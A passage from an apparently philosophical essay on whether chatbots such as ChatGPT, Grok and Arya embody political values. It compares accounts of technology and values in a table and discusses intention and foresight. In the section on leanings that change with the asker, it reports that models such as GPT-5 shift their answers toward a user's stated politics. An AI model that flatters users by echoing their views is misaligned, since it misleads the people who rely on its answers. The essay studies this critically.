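Chat models may show all three kinds of bias. Training text with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents is a source of preexisting bias. *Measuring the Machine* similarly argues that cultural assumptions in the text become part of a model's learned representations "whether intended or not". A model's tendency to pick the option labelled A is a technical bias. Emergent bias might arise when people use a general-purpose chatbot to choose a political party. But Friedman and Nissenbaum reserve the word "bias" for systematic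 discrimination that is also unfair, so their classification can't show by itself whether a leaning is wrong.

### ChatGPT, Grok and Arya compared

The table applies each view to the three chatbots.

| View | ChatGPT's unintended left leaning | xAI's steering of Grok to the right | Gab's conservative aim for Arya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Poel and Kroes | Not embodied; ChatGPT partly fails to embody even-handedness | Embodied on issues where the steering worked | Embodied in quiz answers at most |
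| Klenk, as extended by Tollon | Embodied weakly, through default answers | Embodied where default answers favour the right | Conservative in quizzes, left-leaning in the Post's test |
| Pitt | No embodied value | No embodied value | No embodied value |
| Swoboda and Lauwaert | Possible, if an internal ranking favours the left | Stronger case, because xAI intended it | Weaker case, because Arya's choices are inconsistent |
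| Co-production | People attribute partiality to ChatGPT | People attribute conservatism to Grok, or deny it | Gab attributes conservatism to Arya; test results give others reason to doubt it |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Mostly preexisting bias, if unfair | Preexisting bias that somebody added deliberately, if unfair | Any left leaning that remains is probably preexisting |
| Brey | Accidental factor | Intentional factor | Intentional factor in quizzes, accidental in the Post's test |

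The choice between the intentional-history and affordance accounts matters most for ChatGPT. The two accounts lead to largely the same conclusion about Grok, since xAI's chief disliked certain answers and some of them then changed in the direction he wanted. It would still be too sweeping to say that Grok embodies conservative values, because many of its answers in the Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments, which xAI presumably did not want. Grok may therefore embody a conservative value on the fertility question and have an unintended leaning, much like ChatGPT's, on many others.

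Grok also illustrates Klenk's question of whose intentions count when a team designs something. Musk announced that he would fix an answer, engineers carried out the change, and other people at xAI chose the training text. They may have had different aims, and Musk's public posts are not a design document. If only the engineers' aims count, outsiders know very little about which values anyone intended for Grok.

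Arya looks like the badly designed pacemaker, because Gab stated its aim plainly but Arya's answers in the Post's test supported the left far more often than the right. But the comparison may be unfair to Gab. Van de Poel's definition concerns proper use, and the Post's system prompt may have replaced instructions that Gab considers part of the product. A pacemaker that fails after someone has erased its settings isn't necessarily badly designed. The inconsistent quiz answers are better evidence that Arya is badly designed, since they don't depend on the Post's prompt.

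### A leaning that changes with the asker

GPT-5's answers on the Political Compass moved from left to right when Törnberg and Schimmel presented the asker as a conservative Republican. Most people would conclude that a person whose politics reversed like this had no settled politics. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, reports that models show different values when a prompt gives them a different profile, and that this conflicts with the assumption in theories of human values that values are stable.

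A property can be real and still depend on conditions, as when salt dissolves in water but not in oil. Klenk's definition allows for this because it includes the people and the conditions. GPT-5 can give left-wing answers to people who reveal nothing about themselves and right-wing answers to people who introduce themselves as conservative Republicans. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly treats a model's values as a probability distribution over answers instead of a fixed position. It finds that advanced models nevertheless converge on a concentrated core of values, so variation in single answers is compatible with a stable overall pattern.

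The danger is that any behaviour, however erratic, becomes a "value" if the list of conditions is long enough. A simpler description may be preferable if it predicts the answers as well. One possibility is

score = default + pull × cue

where the cue is 0 with no introduction and 1 when the asker claims to be a conservative Republican. GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47, so its default is −1.07 and its pull is 1.54. GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50, so its pull is only 0.62. The two models have almost the same default, but GPT-5 adapts about two and a half times as much. A test without an introduction would miss this difference entirely.

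If the models had only a fixed ideology, their answers would not shift toward the asker's views. If they were only agreeable, their default answers should be close to neutral, unless they assume that an unidentified asker is on the left. Their similar answers to a supposed retiree or student count against that explanation. So these models probably have both a mild left-wing default and a tendency to agree with the person asking.

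The default leaning is the better candidate for an embodied value in most conversations, because few people state their party before asking a question. Agreeableness may matter more as chatbots remember more about their users, though the Princeton audit found only a small shift when ChatGPT could use its memory. Neither trait looks intended. OpenAI has warned against sycophantic AI, but training on human ratings can reward answers that people like to hear. ChatGPT therefore doesn't embody agreeableness on the intentional-history account either. It may do so on the affordance account, because it lets people hear their own opinions repeated in better prose, and there is some reason to oppose that in politics.

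We should not conclude that GPT-5 embodies conservative values while it is talking to a conservative. Swoboda and Lauwaert come close to implying this, because they count a moral instruction in the prompt as one way of building values into an agent. If a sentence in the prompt is enough, a user can give a model new values just by saying they are conservative. Van de Poel's account handles this case better, because the sentence came from the user and was not part of OpenAI's design.

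### Knowing about a leaning and keeping it

A company that releases a model with a known leaning, as OpenAI and Meta have done, doesn't necessarily intend the leaning. Similarly, a dentist who gives an injection knows it will hurt but doesn't intend the pain.

A common test of whether someone intended an effect is whether they would have failed to get something they wanted if it had not occurred. A dentist knows an injection will hurt but would be pleased if it didn't. OpenAI would presumably be pleased if ChatGPT's leaning disappeared and nothing else changed. xAI, by contrast, would have failed at something if Grok's answers had not changed. By this test, foreseeing a leaning is not enough to make it intended.

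Van de Poel allows an unintended value to become embodied later if people come to want it and redesign the system around it, which he expects mostly when the effect is welcome. Knowing about an unwelcome effect creates a duty to redesign. The developer's reason for keeping a leaning therefore matters. If a company can't remove the leaning, its model fails to embody even-handedness. If the company keeps it because it likes the politics, the leaning becomes intended and can become embodied. A company that doesn't care is harder to judge. It deserves more blame than a company that tried hard and failed, but its model embodies no more partiality. On the affordance account, the two models embody the same partiality if they behave alike.

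The line between keeping and intending is also less clear for language models than for dikes. Developers train several versions of a model, test them, and keep the ones they prefer, so selecting is a large part of designing. If a company has five versions and chooses the one that is best at writing code, which also happens to lean furthest left, it did not design the model for the leaning. But if its testers preferred that version partly because they found its political answers more sensible, the leaning helped the model get selected, and it is much harder to maintain that nobody designed for it. The company might not know which of these happened, because testers rarely record all their reasons for liking an answer.

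People's judgments about intention also depend on whether they approve of the result. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, participants read about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. Most participants said he harmed the environment intentionally when the programme did harm, but most said he did not help it intentionally when the programme did good. People who dislike ChatGPT's leaning may likewise be quicker to call it intended than people who don't mind it, even if both groups agree about everything OpenAI knew and did.
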